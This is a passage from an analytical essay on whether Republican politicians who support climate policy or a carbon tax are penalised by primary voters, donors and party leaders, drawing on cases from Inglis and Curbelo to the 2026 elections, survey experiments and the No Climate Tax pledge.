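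Castle and Kirk both gave up House seats to run for the Senate after casting the same vote on cap-and-trade. Kirk told Republicans during the campaign that he would oppose cap-and-trade as a senator, and he won his primary in February 2010. Castle's primary was in September, after a summer of Tea Party victories, and was open only to registered Republicans. As late as July, Inside Climate News expected him to "glide through", but he lost to Christine O'Donnell by about 3,500 votes out of roughly 57,600. With a margin that small, cap-and-trade could have decided the race, but so could guns, abortion or the bailout.

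O'Donnell then lost in November by 17 points, in a race that forecasters had expected Castle to win. So a party does not always protect a moderate, even when it stands to lose the seat.

Flake and Curtis won in conservative states, so their cases are more relevant to Inglis's than those of the New Jersey members. Flake took 69 percent in his 2012 Senate primary, three years after he signed on to the bill that supposedly ended Inglis's career. He had spent a decade fighting earmarks and federal spending, so backing a tax swap did not make him look as if he had changed sides. Curtis promoted clean energy and innovation more than any tax. In Utah's 2024 Senate race, Trump endorsed one of Curtis's opponents, Trent Staggs, and the few thousand activists who were delegates to the state party's convention preferred Staggs by more than two to one. But Curtis had also collected enough signatures to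 qualify for the primary ballot without them, and the wider primary electorate chose him over Staggs and two others with just under half the vote. Climate was only one of the differences between Curtis and Staggs.

None of the eight ever lost a House primary. Bono Mack, Kirk and Lance lost general elections in 2012, 2016 and 2018, and LoBiondo and Reichert retired. Smith is still in office, and this November he was the only Republican New Jersey elected to the House. Flake and Rooney declined to run again after breaking with Trump. Rooney announced his departure in October 2019, a day after he refused to rule out impeachment. In that period, opposing Trump seems to have put Republicans' careers at far greater risk than supporting a carbon tax.

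### Curbelo and the caucus of 2018

Curbelo represented the southern tip of Florida, where the sea regularly floods the streets. In 2016 he cofounded the Climate Solutions Caucus, a House group that admitted members in pairs, one from each party. In July 2018 he introduced a carbon tax of $24 a ton, with most of the revenue going to highways and other infrastructure. He won his primary easily a month later and lost his seat in November.

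Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns against all tax increases, said Curbelo should have won but "was talked into pushing an energy tax on all Americans" and that, as a result, "voters kicked him out of office". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Climate Caucus Republicans Suffer A String Of Election Defeats* used Inglis's defeat eight years earlier against Curbelo. It compared the two losses and stated as fact the simplest explanation for Inglis's, that he had lost largely over the carbon tax.

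Curbelo replied, "Those are fraudulent claims," in the Washington Examiner's *Defiant in defeat, Carlos Curbelo says climate change activism will help GOP* (2018). republicEn, the group Inglis founded, quoted him calling climate change "a winning issue for me".

Curbelo's argument is the stronger one. Hillary Clinton had carried his district in 2016, as Mother Jones' *Future of House Climate Caucus In Doubt As Carlos Curbelo Concedes* noted, and Democrats had made him a top target from the start, according to Axios' *Carlos Curbelo, Republican leader on climate, loses tight Florida race* (2018). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, backed the winner, Debbie Mucarsel-Powell, and called her a "true climate champion", so voters who hated the carbon tax would have had little reason to choose her. E&E News' *Carlos Curbelo doesn’t care what you think* reported that the Republican Party's House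 campaign committee ran an advertisement accusing her of taking money from coal interests, which suggests that Republican strategists also thought green credentials helped in the district.

Norquist could still be right if some conservatives stayed home because of the tax, and in a race that close it would not have taken many. But he offered no evidence that they did. Curbelo's claim of a "winning issue" is also hard to accept fully, given that he lost. The American Energy Alliance, a free-market group, bought advertisements attacking him. He got little reward from the other side either, as the Sierra Club and NextGen America, the donor Tom Steyer's group, supported his opponent.

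The rest of the caucus did badly too. Steve Milloy, a longtime critic of climate policy, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Republicans can't be afraid to fight the green agenda* that voters defeated more than a third of its 45 Republicans. That would be at least 16 people, or about half of all the House Republicans who lost that November, though the caucus included only about a fifth of the party's members. These defeats are weak evidence of how much membership hurt them, because Republicans often joined when their seats were already vulnerable. By Milloy's count, Democrats targeted 24 of the 30 Republicans who were in the caucus in 2017. CleanTechnica's *GOP Members Of Climate Solutions Caucus Lose Big In Blue Wave* (2018) suggested that many may have signed up only to look moderate before a difficult election.

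A July 2018 House vote on a resolution denouncing a carbon tax allows a rough comparison. The resolution passed, with four caucus Republicans voting against it and the other 39 voting for it, according to ThinkProgress (2018). Of the four, Fitzpatrick won in November, Curbelo and Mia Love of Utah lost, and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida was retiring. Across all 43, CleanTechnica counted 20 who kept their seats and 23 who lost or retired, so about half of the 39 also left, even though they had voted to denounce the tax.

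Climate activists drew the opposite lesson from the same election. Peter Roskam, a caucus member from the Chicago suburbs, had once called climate science "junk science", and in 2017 he scored 3 percent on an environmental scorecard. He lost to a Democrat who campaigned on clean energy. Members of Young Evangelicals for Climate Action, who had taken Roskam on a nature hike that September, argued in the Daily Herald's *What the 6th District race can teach vulnerable Republicans on climate change* that he had moved too little and too late. Their evidence is no stronger than Norquist's, since 30 House Republicans with varied climate records lost that November.

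Inglis and Castle lost in primaries, where Republicans are punished for straying too far from the party. Roskam lost a general election in a swing district, where a candidate can be defeated simply for being a Republican. An ambitious conservative can therefore learn something about what the party will tolerate from Castle's defeat, but very little from Roskam's.

At least one caucus member did lose a primary in 2018: Mark Sanford, another South Carolinian. But Sanford had spent two years criticizing Trump, who endorsed the challenger a few hours before the polls closed.

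### The Republicans who defended the tax credits

In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law that gives companies tax credits for building projects such as wind farms, solar plants and battery factories. When Republicans took full control in 2025, they planned to scale back the credits to help pay for a large tax cut. On March 9, 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chairman of the tax-writing committee and asked for any changes to be "targeted and pragmatic". They wrote about utility bills, factories and "energy dominance" and did not use the word "climate". Their position was much milder than supporting a carbon tax. *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025) noted that the law had brought billions of dollars in investment to the signers' districts.

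At first they sounded ready to fight. "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support," said Andrew Garbarino of New York, who organized the letter, in a report reproduced in Climate Power's *House Republican support grows for keeping clean energy tax breaks*. But within days another signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, said the credits were "not a red line" for him, according to *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans* (Brugger, 2025). In May, Jen Kiggans of Virginia and 13 colleagues issued a joint statement on the committee's draft (Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans, *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform*, 2025). All 14 had signed the letter, but a third of the letter's signers did not join the statement.

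The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025) reports that all 21 voted on July 3 for the final bill, which gutted the credits. It passed 218 to 214, so if any two of them had voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie. The magazine asked all 21 to explain their votes, and only Don Bacon of Nebraska answered. He said he had not got all he wanted on wind and solar but "had to weigh the bill in its entirety", and that making the lower income tax rates permanent mattered more.

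The signers' results in 2026 were dismal.

| Outcome | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to a Democrat in November | 9 | Bresnahan, Ciscomani, Evans, Kean, Kiggans, Lawler, Mackenzie, Miller-Meeks, Valadao |
| Lost to another Republican in November | 1 | Kim |
| Did not seek reelection to the House | 5 | Amodei, Bacon, Carter, James, Newhouse |
| Won reelection | 6 | Fong, Garbarino, Houchin, Hurd, Joyce, LaLota |

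Sixteen of these Republicans ran again. None lost a party primary, but ten (63 percent) lost in November, compared with about a fifth of all House Republicans on the November ballot. Young Kim's defeat was unusual because California's new map put her in the same district as another Republican incumbent, Ken Calvert.

Kiggans's vote was the hardest to reconcile with her record, because she had presented herself as a leading Republican defender of renewables. A Democratic operative quoted in Milloy's Washington Examiner article accused her of a "brazen flip-flop". Elaine Luria, the Democrat she had unseated in 2022, beat her in November. Milloy had predicted a close race however she voted, because Trump had carried her district by only about 1,000 votes. WHRO's *Luria declares victory in 2nd Congressional District, taking back seat she lost* (2026) also described the district as a bellwether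 for national trends.

The national swing was large enough to account for Kiggans's defeat. She won by 3.8 points in 2024, when Republicans won the House popular vote by 2.6. This year they lost it by about 14, a shift of nearly 17 points. Fitzpatrick had won by 13 in 2024, according to WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026), and he lost as well, even though he voted the opposite way from Kiggans on the credits. He and Massie were the only House Republicans to vote against the final tax bill. Associated Press' *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House* (2026) reported that Fitzpatrick's opponent attacked him for avoiding town halls and for not standing up to Trump on tariffs and gas prices.

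Several groups nevertheless claimed the results for clean energy. Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress* reported that most of the Republicans that the super PAC Invest in Tomorrow Coalition targeted had lost, and Heatmap News' *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* (2026) reported that the committee was already looking to 2028. The League of Conservation Voters' *The Energy Election* (2026) declared that voters had chosen clean energy. Energy prices were an issue, but Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy*, listed them alongside corruption and data centers. Also, a committee that picks vulnerable targets in a landslide will win most of its races whatever it spends. The Ogles primary is better evidence of the effect of the super PAC's spending, because the national mood against Republicans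 could not have beaten him in a primary. Even there, the challenger also had the help of new district lines and the governor's endorsement.

A week before the election, Alex Flint, who runs the conservative group Alliance for Market Solutions, predicted that constructive Republicans would lose "not because of that issue, but because it's a wave election" (Davidson and Cama, 2026, *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout*). The Conservative Climate Caucus had 66 House members going into November, but 15 of them were retiring, were seeking other offices or had lost primaries. Its chair, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, lost in the general election, as did two of its vice chairs, Kiggans and Juan Ciscomani.

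### What a count of defeats leaves out

These cases are a misleading sample because they include only Republicans who chose to take a public position. When the threat of losing is more convincing, fewer of the members at risk speak up, so there are fewer defeats to count. Suppose 50 members privately favor a carbon tax. Ten represent districts where saying so carries a 2 percent risk of losing the primary, and 40 represent districts where the risk is 50 percent. Only the ten speak up. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them loses, in which case anyone who counts defeats will conclude that supporting a carbon tax is safe. Had all 50 spoken, about 20 would have lost.

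House votes are consistent with Republicans keeping quiet about climate change out of fear for their careers. In July 2017, 46 House Republicans joined the Democrats to save a Defense Department study of how climate change affects national security, according to Audubon's *Republican Carlos Curbelo Is Ready to Unite Congress Against Climate Change*. A year later, only six declined to support the resolution against a carbon tax. Fear could explain the drop, but so could honest disagreement, since many Republicans accept that the climate is changing and still dislike new taxes. The votes alone don't show which motive a member had.

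Counts of primary defeats also leave out members who retired to avoid one. In the eight elections from 2010 to 2024, 57 House members lost primaries and 340 retired. People leave Congress because of age, money, boredom or higher ambitions. But if only one in ten of the retirees had left to avoid losing a primary, primaries would have ended 91 careers instead of 57.

In swing districts the bias is reversed. Members there have a reason to advertise their concern about the climate, since it sets them apart from their party, and they are also the first to lose when the party becomes unpopular. Counting their November defeats therefore makes climate advocacy look more dangerous than it is, while counting primary defeats makes it look safer. Some of the coverage in 2018 added the two counts together, but the total means very little.

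The retreat over the tax credits may be the clearest recent sign of deterrence, because it happened before anybody had lost a seat over them. Twenty-one members signed the letter, 14 joined the statement in May, and none voted against the bill in July. Davidson and Cama also reported that conservatives who work on climate in Congress had toned down their advocacy since Trump returned to office. Fear of a primary cannot explain all of these votes, because Bacon voted for the bill three days after announcing on June 30 that he would not run again.

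## Voters, donors and party leaders as sources of the penalty

A Republican who keeps quiet about climate change may fear primary voters, donors, or the colleagues who hand out committee posts. Voters are the easiest to study, because a researcher can invent a candidate, change one thing the candidate says, and count the votes lost as a result.

### Two experiments with invented candidates

In November 2010, five months after Inglis lost his runoff, Stanford University researchers telephoned 1,000 Americans and described an imaginary Senate candidate. *American Public Opinion on Climate Change and Its Impact on Voting*, by Krosnick, MacInnis and Villar, reports the experiment. Everyone heard the candidate's views on two subjects, such as terrorism and the economy. A third of the sample heard nothing else. Another third also heard the candidate say that burning fossil fuels had warmed the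 planet and that the country should switch to renewable energy. The remaining third also heard the candidate call global warming a hoax and cap-and-trade a "job killer".

| Would vote for the candidate | No climate statement | Pro-climate statement | Skeptical statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 65% | 77% | 48% |
| Democrats | 53% | 74% | 37% |
| Independents | 63% | 79% | 44% |
| Republicans | 83% | 78% | 76% |

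Republicans barely reacted to either statement. The candidate lost 5 points among them with the pro-climate one, which could easily be chance. If Republicans were about 30 percent of the sample, each group contained roughly 100 of them, and the margin of error on the difference was about 11 points. The result therefore fits anything from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 16. That is good evidence against a mass defection, but a survey of this size could have missed a loss of 10 points, which would matter a great deal in a close primary.

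The wording was also favorable to the candidate, who claimed to agree with "most of the residents of our great State", promised energy "made in America" and said that nobody would have to change their lifestyle. The statement didn't mention a tax, and no opponent replied to it. The candidate must also have sounded conservative on other subjects, since far more Republicans than Democrats were willing to vote for the version of the candidate who said nothing about climate. Jeff Flake had the same advantage in Arizona.

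The Stanford team concluded that Republican candidates had "even more to gain" than Democrats from a green position, according to Scientific American's *"Green" Positions on Climate Change Can Help All Candidates, Survey Finds*. The team reasoned that in a general election, a Republican can pick up independents and some Democrats. Bruce Cain, a Berkeley political scientist who was not on the team, agreed and predicted that Mitt Romney would not "be hurt badly" in the 2012 presidential race by his moderate views on greenhouse gases. Romney was apparently unwilling to take the risk. By December 2011 he had backed away from his earlier statements that humans were warming the planet, as Davenport (2011) reported in *Heads in the Sand* in National Journal. Jon Huntsman, the one candidate who stood by the science, was polling at about 1 percent in the Republican primary, though having just served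 as Obama's ambassador to China may also have hurt him.

A more recent experiment did find a loss among Republicans. This summer Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his team surveyed about 3,500 people in two waves, weighted to match the American electorate. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented candidates whose priorities varied at random to isolate the effect of each priority. Making climate change a top priority raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 4.5 percentage points among all voters, according to Kiowa County Press' *Poll*. It made no difference among people open to voting Republican, and it hurt the candidate among committed Republicans.

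Mildenberger was testing advice to Democrats, some of whom had stopped talking about climate after losing the 2024 election. His colleague Gabriel De Roche told Kiowa County Press that the gain came from voters who were open to voting for Democrats, and few of those vote in Republican primaries. The researchers also found that supporters of climate action are far more motivated to vote on the issue than its opponents are. That helps a candidate in a general election, but fewer of those supporters vote in Republican primaries.

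The two experiments are easy to reconcile because they cover different groups of Republicans. The Stanford figure is an average over all Republicans, including those who never vote in primaries, whereas Mildenberger looked separately at committed Republicans, who presumably dominate primaries. Suppose a candidate who takes a pro-climate stand loses 12 points among committed Republicans and none among the rest. If a third of all Republicans are committed, the average loss is 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the Stanford survey. If three-quarters of primary voters are committed, the loss in the primary is 9 points, enough to turn a 55–45 win into a 54–46 defeat.

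The candidates also differed in that Stanford's held an opinion about warming and liked renewable energy, while Mildenberger's ranked climate above other concerns. A committed Republican might tolerate the opinion but object to the ranking, particularly since respondents in Mildenberger's surveys placed climate 12th out of 15 issues. About 60 percent of the Republicans he surveyed would support a government program to invest in solar and wind power, and putting "climate" in the description did not reduce that support.

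### How primary voters differ

Yale University polling shows a similar split within the party. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, Hoplamazian reported in *Young Republicans tried to focus GOP presidential contenders to act on climate* that about 13 percent of conservative Republicans said they would prefer a candidate who supports climate action, compared with almost half of moderate and liberal Republicans. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, reports that 58 percent of all registered voters prefer such a candidate and 14 percent prefer one who opposes action. A Republican can therefore lose the nomination for supporting climate action even when most voters favor it.

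Geography adds to the problem. The New Republic's *Republicans Care About Climate Change Too* reported that 49 percent of Republicans in South Carolina accept that the planet is warming, compared with 62 percent in New York. South Carolina votes early in presidential primaries, so its Republicans have more influence over the choice of nominee than New York's do.

*Climate Politics in the Primaries* (2026), published in Political Research Quarterly, compares primary voters' views on climate and environmental policy with those of people who skip primaries, and examines how the difference affects politicians' incentives. It uses several waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Voters' opinions only partly determine those incentives, because a primary voter may dislike a member's position on climate and still vote for the member.

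The political scientist Laurel Harbridge-Yong surveyed people in California, Michigan and Nevada in 2024 about politics in general. According to the Institute for Policy Research's *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?*, likely primary voters were more ideologically extreme than likely general-election voters and had a wider gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one. That dislike of the other party can sometimes protect a moderate, because people with the widest gap were more likely to choose the candidate they thought could win in November over the one closest to their own views. Republicans in Delaware nevertheless rejected Castle, who was favored to win the seat.

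### Why advocates' polls look better

Groups that campaign for climate policy have published much more encouraging numbers. In 2022 the Climate Leadership Council and Americans for Carbon Dividends, which promote a carbon tax with the money returned to households, polled 1,000 Republicans who vote regularly. *Republican Voters Want Climate Leadership* (Rice, 2022) reported that 68 percent would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the groups' policy and 17 percent would be less likely. Rice answered "a resounding no" to the question of whether Republicans run any risk with their base by being active on climate.

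The policy in that question was a fee on imports, based on the carbon emitted in making them. In the same poll, 73 percent agreed that China was the greatest immediate obstacle to cutting world emissions, and 75 percent supported a fee on high-carbon imports from China, Russia and other foreign polluters. Someone who wants to punish China could give all of these answers without caring about the climate. Inglis's tax, by contrast, would have raised the price of gasoline for his constituents in Greenville. Questions about being "more likely" to support a candidate also let people express approval of an idea without giving up anything else they want from a politician. Respondents in a conjoint experiment have to choose between candidates who differ in several ways, so the smaller effects found that way, such as Mildenberger's, are more believable.

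Rice also found that members of the Conservative Climate Caucus won 62 of their 67 House primaries in 2022, and attributed the five losses to redistricting, ethics violations or votes on other subjects. That is a loss rate of 7.5 percent, about twice the 3.7 percent rate for all House members who sought reelection that year. Even if Rice is right about each loss, the record doesn't show that caucus members were unusually safe. Joining a caucus is also a much smaller step than proposing a tax.

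### Why members follow primary voters

Politicians act on what they expect voters to do, and there is good evidence that they give primary voters extra weight. *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2023) uses 64,600 people's answers on 21 issues, including whether the Environmental Protection Agency should regulate carbon dioxide, to work out what each of the 100 senators' primary and general-election voters wanted. Majorities of both groups agreed in 1,504 of the 2,100 combinations of senator and issue, and in the other 596 the senator had to disappoint one group.

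Their model of that choice multiplies net support for a policy within an electorate (the percentage in favor minus the percentage against) by how much an incumbent's margin improves when a voter agrees with the incumbent on the issue instead of disagreeing. Suppose that primary voters oppose a limit on carbon emissions by 65 to 35, general-election voters favor it by 58 to 42, and agreement adds 20 points to the margin in a primary and 10 in a general election. Supporting the limit then lowers the senator's margin by 6 points in the primary (0.30 × 20) and raises it by only 1.6 points in the general election (0.16 × 10).

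These numbers are invented, but both patterns behind them are real. Primary voters were the more united group in 73 percent of the cases where the two electorates disagreed. A survey experiment also showed that agreement with the incumbent affects votes more in a primary than in a general election, probably because all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party and voters have to judge them on something else. From these two findings, Anderson and colleagues calculated that siding with primary voters is the better choice for senators on 84 percent of the issues where the electorates conflict. Senators' actual votes on such issues also followed primary voters more closely.

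On these figures, this is a sensible response to the incentives, though it can look like cowardice. The size of the danger is uncertain. Some of the research that the three authors cite concludes that legislators face no real threat for supporting compromises that the general electorate wants, and the evidence on whether primary voters hold different views from the rest of their party is mixed. But the model does not depend on primary voters being more extreme, because a group made up almost entirely of Republicans will be more united on most issues than one that includes Democrats.

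Members may also misjudge what their voters think. Most polls are national, and officials rarely have useful survey data on their own constituents, as Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* (2020) points out. Aides must therefore guess what Republicans in the district think about carbon prices, often from phone calls, meetings with lobbyists and the mood at local party events. If the district's Republicans are evenly divided but opponents of climate policy are five times as likely to call, an aide who counts the calls will conclude that 83 percent are opposed. The general public seems to make a similar mistake. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026, Vol. I* (2026) found that most Americans are concerned about climate change but think that most others are not. However, ecoAmerica campaigns on climate, and its survey did not test the guesses of congressional aides,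 so misjudgment by congressional offices is a plausible but unproven reason for excessive fear of voters.

Republicans' fear of discussing climate change was visible in 2011, when National Journal reporters tried to ask every Republican in Congress whether the climate was warming, how much humans had to do with it and what the government should do. Only 65 of them, fewer than a quarter, agreed to answer, and the members who seemed eager to talk were outright skeptics. Twenty of the 65 said that climate change was causing the Earth to warm, and just five attributed a significant amount of it to humans. One House aide asked whether the answers could be anonymous and, when told they could not, said that the member was unable to respond. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming told a reporter in an elevator that it was not the time for that conversation, and put his phone to his ear as soon as the doors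 opened.

Most Republican candidates' websites also left out climate during the 2010 campaign. Krosnick and colleagues found no mention of it on the sites of 83 percent of Republican Senate candidates and 78 percent of Republican House candidates. Of the House candidates, 16 percent took a skeptical position and 6 percent took a green one.

### The No Climate Tax pledge

Some of the caution came from a deliberate campaign. Americans for Prosperity is an advocacy group founded in 2004 with help from Charles and David Koch, the brothers who were the principal owners of the oil and chemicals company Koch Industries. The group introduced its No Climate Tax pledge in July 2008, and Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas was the first to sign it, according to ThinkProgress' *What Would Happen If Candidates And Elected Officials Were Asked To Sign*. That was ten months before Inglis introduced his carbon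 tax bill and nearly two years before he lost.

Signers of the pledge promised to oppose climate legislation that would increase the government's total revenue. By late 2010 they included John Boehner, the incoming speaker of the House, and the other nine members of his leadership team. In *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action*, Inside Climate News counted at least 153 signers in the next House and 20 in the next Senate, none of them Democrats. In July 2013 there were 144 in the House and 25 in the Senate, according to Facing South's *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013). In both years, about six in ten House Republicans had signed.

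The pledge's literal wording allowed Inglis's bill, which was revenue-neutral. James Valvo, the group's government affairs manager, told Inside Climate News that signers could vote for a climate bill that brought in no net revenue, and added, "We don't advocate on the science." Jim DiPeso of Republicans for Environmental Protection likewise said that a carbon price with every penny returned to taxpayers would "thread the needle", but hardly any Republicans tried it.

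The group's president, Tim Phillips, described its work differently. He told Davenport in 2011 that Republican candidates who "play footsie on this issue" do so at their "political peril". He said most of the people who take part in choosing Republican nominees were suspicious of the science, "and that's our influence". In 2014 the group warned that Republicans who supported a carbon tax or climate regulations would be at "a severe disadvantage in the Republican nomination process". Four Democratic senators, including Whitehouse and Reid, quoted that warning in a 2016 report on fossil fuel money. Phillips also said of congressional Republicans in January 2015 that "we're going to hold them accountable", but MPR News' *Conservative Koch brothers' group puts congressional GOP on notice* (2015) shows that he was presenting a whole agenda, which included repeal of the estate tax.

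The warnings are on the record, and the people who made them were proud of them, but any effect on behavior can only be inferred. Phillips had reason to exaggerate their effect, since donors like to hear that their money works. Whitehouse and his colleagues had reason to believe him, because a rich and hidden opponent helped explain why their bills kept failing.

The most quoted statistic does not show whether signing the pledge attracted money from Koch Industries. Voters elected 85 new Republicans to the House in 2010. Of these, 76 had signed the pledge as candidates, and 57 of the 76 (75 percent) received money from the company's political action committee, according to Grist's *Koch brothers*. To tell whether signing made a difference, one would also need the figure for the nine who did not sign. If seven of them received Koch money, their share would be 78 percent, and signing would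 have made no difference. Even a large gap between signers and non-signers could mean only that the company gave to people who already agreed with it.

North Carolina raises the same difficulty. Its legislature had more signers than any other state's, with 17 senators and 25 House members, and Americans for Prosperity spent more than $284,000 on the state's legislative races in 2010. Facing South links the signers to the spending through Art Pope, a rich retailer and longtime director of the group who also gave directly to many of the signers. Pope could have been paying for their position or rewarding one they already held.

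An article quoted in the blog post *How David Koch Worked to Destroy the Planet* says that Koch Industries stopped funding Inglis after he proposed the carbon tax, gave heavily to Gowdy and helped to organize the activists who shouted at Inglis's town halls. If so, the company penalized him for his position on climate in particular. But other donors left him over Obama, and he lost by far too much for one company's contributions to explain the defeat. Harbridge-Yong found that primary voters, especially Republicans, treat fundraising as a sign that a candidate can win, so a member who loses a donor also loses some credibility with voters.

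Whitehouse and colleagues argue that spending records understate the pressure, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Counts of primary defeats understate it for the same reason, and this is very hard to correct for.

The four senators date the party's change to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission, which allowed corporations to spend unlimited sums on elections. In that year's elections, the five biggest conservative and pro-industry groups spent $105 million on Republican candidates, while the five biggest environmental groups spent $8 million on Democrats, by National Journal's count. Wachob (2017), in *New York Times Rewrites History To Cast GOP Climate Stance As New*, objects to blaming the ruling. The timing supports his objection, because the party had already turned against cap-and-trade in 2009. Unlimited spending may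 have helped to maintain the party's opposition, but it came too late to have caused it.

### Committee posts, floor votes and presidents

Party leaders control rewards that voters don't decide, such as committee chairmanships. Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, had called climate change a "serious problem" on his website and had supported cuts in emissions. After the 2010 election he ran for chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee against Joe Barton of Texas, who questioned how conservative Upton's record was, mainly because Upton had sponsored a law on energy-efficient light bulbs. Upton deleted the words "serious problem" from his website and won the post. By February 2011 he was saying that the planet was warming but that he did not say "it's man-made". He then joined Senator James Inhofe, who had called climate change a hoax, in a bill to overturn the Environmental Protection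 Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

The contest with Barton is the simplest explanation for why Upton changed when he did. Voters had just reelected him, and his next primary was well over a year away. That winter he needed the support of his Republican colleagues, who choose the committee chairs. He may also have had donors in mind, since Koch Industries had given $20,000 to his last campaign.

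Republican leaders disagreed about whether to attack climate science. Barton wanted to hold hearings attacking it, but Boehner told him to drop the idea because Boehner feared people would call Republicans "flat-earthers". Boehner's office decided to fight climate regulations and say nothing about the science. This spared members in swing districts an embarrassing debate, but it gave no political protection to anyone who wanted to speak up.

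A leader can also force members to take sides. In April 2018 Steve Scalise, the House majority whip, whose job is to round up votes for the party, introduced the resolution denouncing a carbon tax. The vote on it put every member's position on record four months before an election, even though the resolution could not change any law and no carbon tax was about to pass. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that the leaders of more than 25 conservative and industry groups endorsed the resolution the day it was introduced. Their letter opposed "any carbon tax", without the 2008 pledge's exception for plans that returned the money. Curbelo and the few other Republicans who voted no had to oppose their own leadership as well as the outside groups.

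Presidents and presidential nominees probably matter most, because they can make a position normal for everyone else. In 2008 John McCain ran an advertisement boasting that he had stood up to President Bush and "sounded the alarm on global warming" (Anchorage Daily News, *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science*, 2017). His running mate, Sarah Palin, said in the vice-presidential debate that she supported a cap on carbon emissions. In July 2008 Boehner told CNN that McCain's position was "not really very different from most Republicans'" and that humans clearly "have something to do with" climate change. Three years later his office refused repeated requests to answer the same question. McCain's candidacy had given Boehner political cover, which he no longer had after McCain lost.

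Trump's statements that global warming is a hoax have had the opposite effect. His influence is hard to separate from that of primary voters, who like him and often agree with him. It also has limits, since Curtis won in Utah against a candidate Trump had endorsed. Nikki Haley, who ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination, acknowledged that climate change is real, but in New Hampshire she campaigned for more pipelines and gas exports. She seems to have judged that primary voters would accept her view of the science as long as it didn't lead to policies that burdened them.

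### The accountability objection

Calling this a "penalty" may make it sound more sinister than it is. If Republicans in Inglis's district did not want a new tax on energy, they were entitled to nominate someone who agreed with them, which is what primaries are for. Nobody has a right to a seat in Congress, and donors may support whom they like. A party that opposes carbon taxes has no reason to put an advocate of one in charge of its energy committee. On this view, a politician who complains about these consequences is objecting to how democracy works.

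The objection is strong when applied to the carbon tax itself. One reply is that the members were answering to the wrong people. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez argue in *The Koch Effect* that most Republicans think global warming is a problem the country should address, while Republican officeholders block nearly every attempt to do so. But people can want the problem addressed without wanting to pay a carbon tax, and those who skip a primary have chosen to let others pick the nominee.

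The penalty also reached people who had proposed no tax and merely accepted the science. The crowd in Spartanburg County booed Inglis for answering a factual question. Upton changed what he said about the cause of warming, and a surgeon would not tell a reporter whether the planet was getting hotter. This is hard to call accountability for a policy, since no policy was under discussion. It also somewhat harms the party, because members who cannot discuss a problem openly are unlikely to develop a conservative answer to it.

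In 2010, most politicians who talked about human-caused warming also wanted to tax or cap emissions, so voters who disliked those policies had some reason to be wary of anyone who raised the subject. But that suspicion becomes more accurate as more voters act on it, because politicians who accept the science but oppose the policies have reason to keep quiet. Suppose that 100 Republican politicians accept the science and 20 of them want a carbon tax. If all 100 say what they think, the chance that a given speaker wants the tax is 20 percent. If 70 of the 80 who oppose the tax keep quiet, 20 of the remaining 30 speakers want it, and the chance rises to 67 percent. The next politician who accepts the science but dislikes the tax then has even more reason to say nothing.

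A politician can escape the penalty by taking an unambiguous policy position, as Kirk did in Illinois when he promised to oppose cap-and-trade.

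## republicEn and the attempt to persuade conservatives

Inglis could not escape as Kirk had, because he still wanted a carbon tax. According to republicEn's biography of him, he left Congress in January 2011, took fellowships at Harvard and then Duke, and launched the Energy and Enterprise Initiative at George Mason University in Virginia in July 2012. He started it with Alex Bozmoski, who had developed rural energy projects in East Africa, according to the American Sustainable Business Council's *Alex Bozmoski*. In the fall of 2014 they renamed it republicEn, where "En" stands for energy and enterprise. They wanted conservatives to accept that the climate was changing and to offer their own answer, which for Inglis meant a revenue-neutral carbon tax. In republicEn's *EcoRight veteran Alex Bozmoski to lead field-wide climate initiatives*, Inglis credits Bozmoski with coining the name "EcoRight"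 for conservative groups like theirs.

### Staff, members and money

In 2018 republicEn had a budget of about $1 million, six staff and 5,890 members, Euronews reported. The group sent an online newsletter and urged its members to talk to others about climate change and carbon pricing.

Its present finances are harder to establish because republicEn belongs to the university's Center for Climate Change Communication and seems to file no tax return of its own. Donors make their checks out to the George Mason University Foundation and write "republicEn.org" on the memo line, according to republicEn's *2025 Year-End Challenge* (2025), an appeal that raised $5,180.

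Gifts that small cannot pay for a staff. The best clue to the larger ones is in the tax filings of DEPLOY/US, which collects money from climate donors and passes it on, mostly to right-of-center groups. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists DEPLOY/US grants to the George Mason University Foundation of $1,025,000 in 2023, $375,000 in 2025 and $502,500 in 2026. None of the entries mentions republicEn, and the foundation raises money for the whole university, so the connection is an inference, though a reasonable one. The head of DEPLOY/US, Andrea Yodsampa, has called republicEn "the vanguard of conservative climate leadership", and Bozmoski went to work for her. If all of the 2026 grant was for republicEn, it would cover about half of the 2018 budget. Fourteen other organizations received more from DEPLOY/US in 2026.

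The Energy Foundation, a San Francisco charity that distributes other donors' climate money, gave George Mason about $450,000 for education and outreach on clean energy. Inside Philanthropy's *In the Climate Fight, Who's Funding the Eco-Right?* (2022) counts that grant as support for the EcoRight. Conservative organizations received less than 1 percent of all climate funding, according to an analysis cited by the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

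### How talking to conservatives could protect a member of Congress

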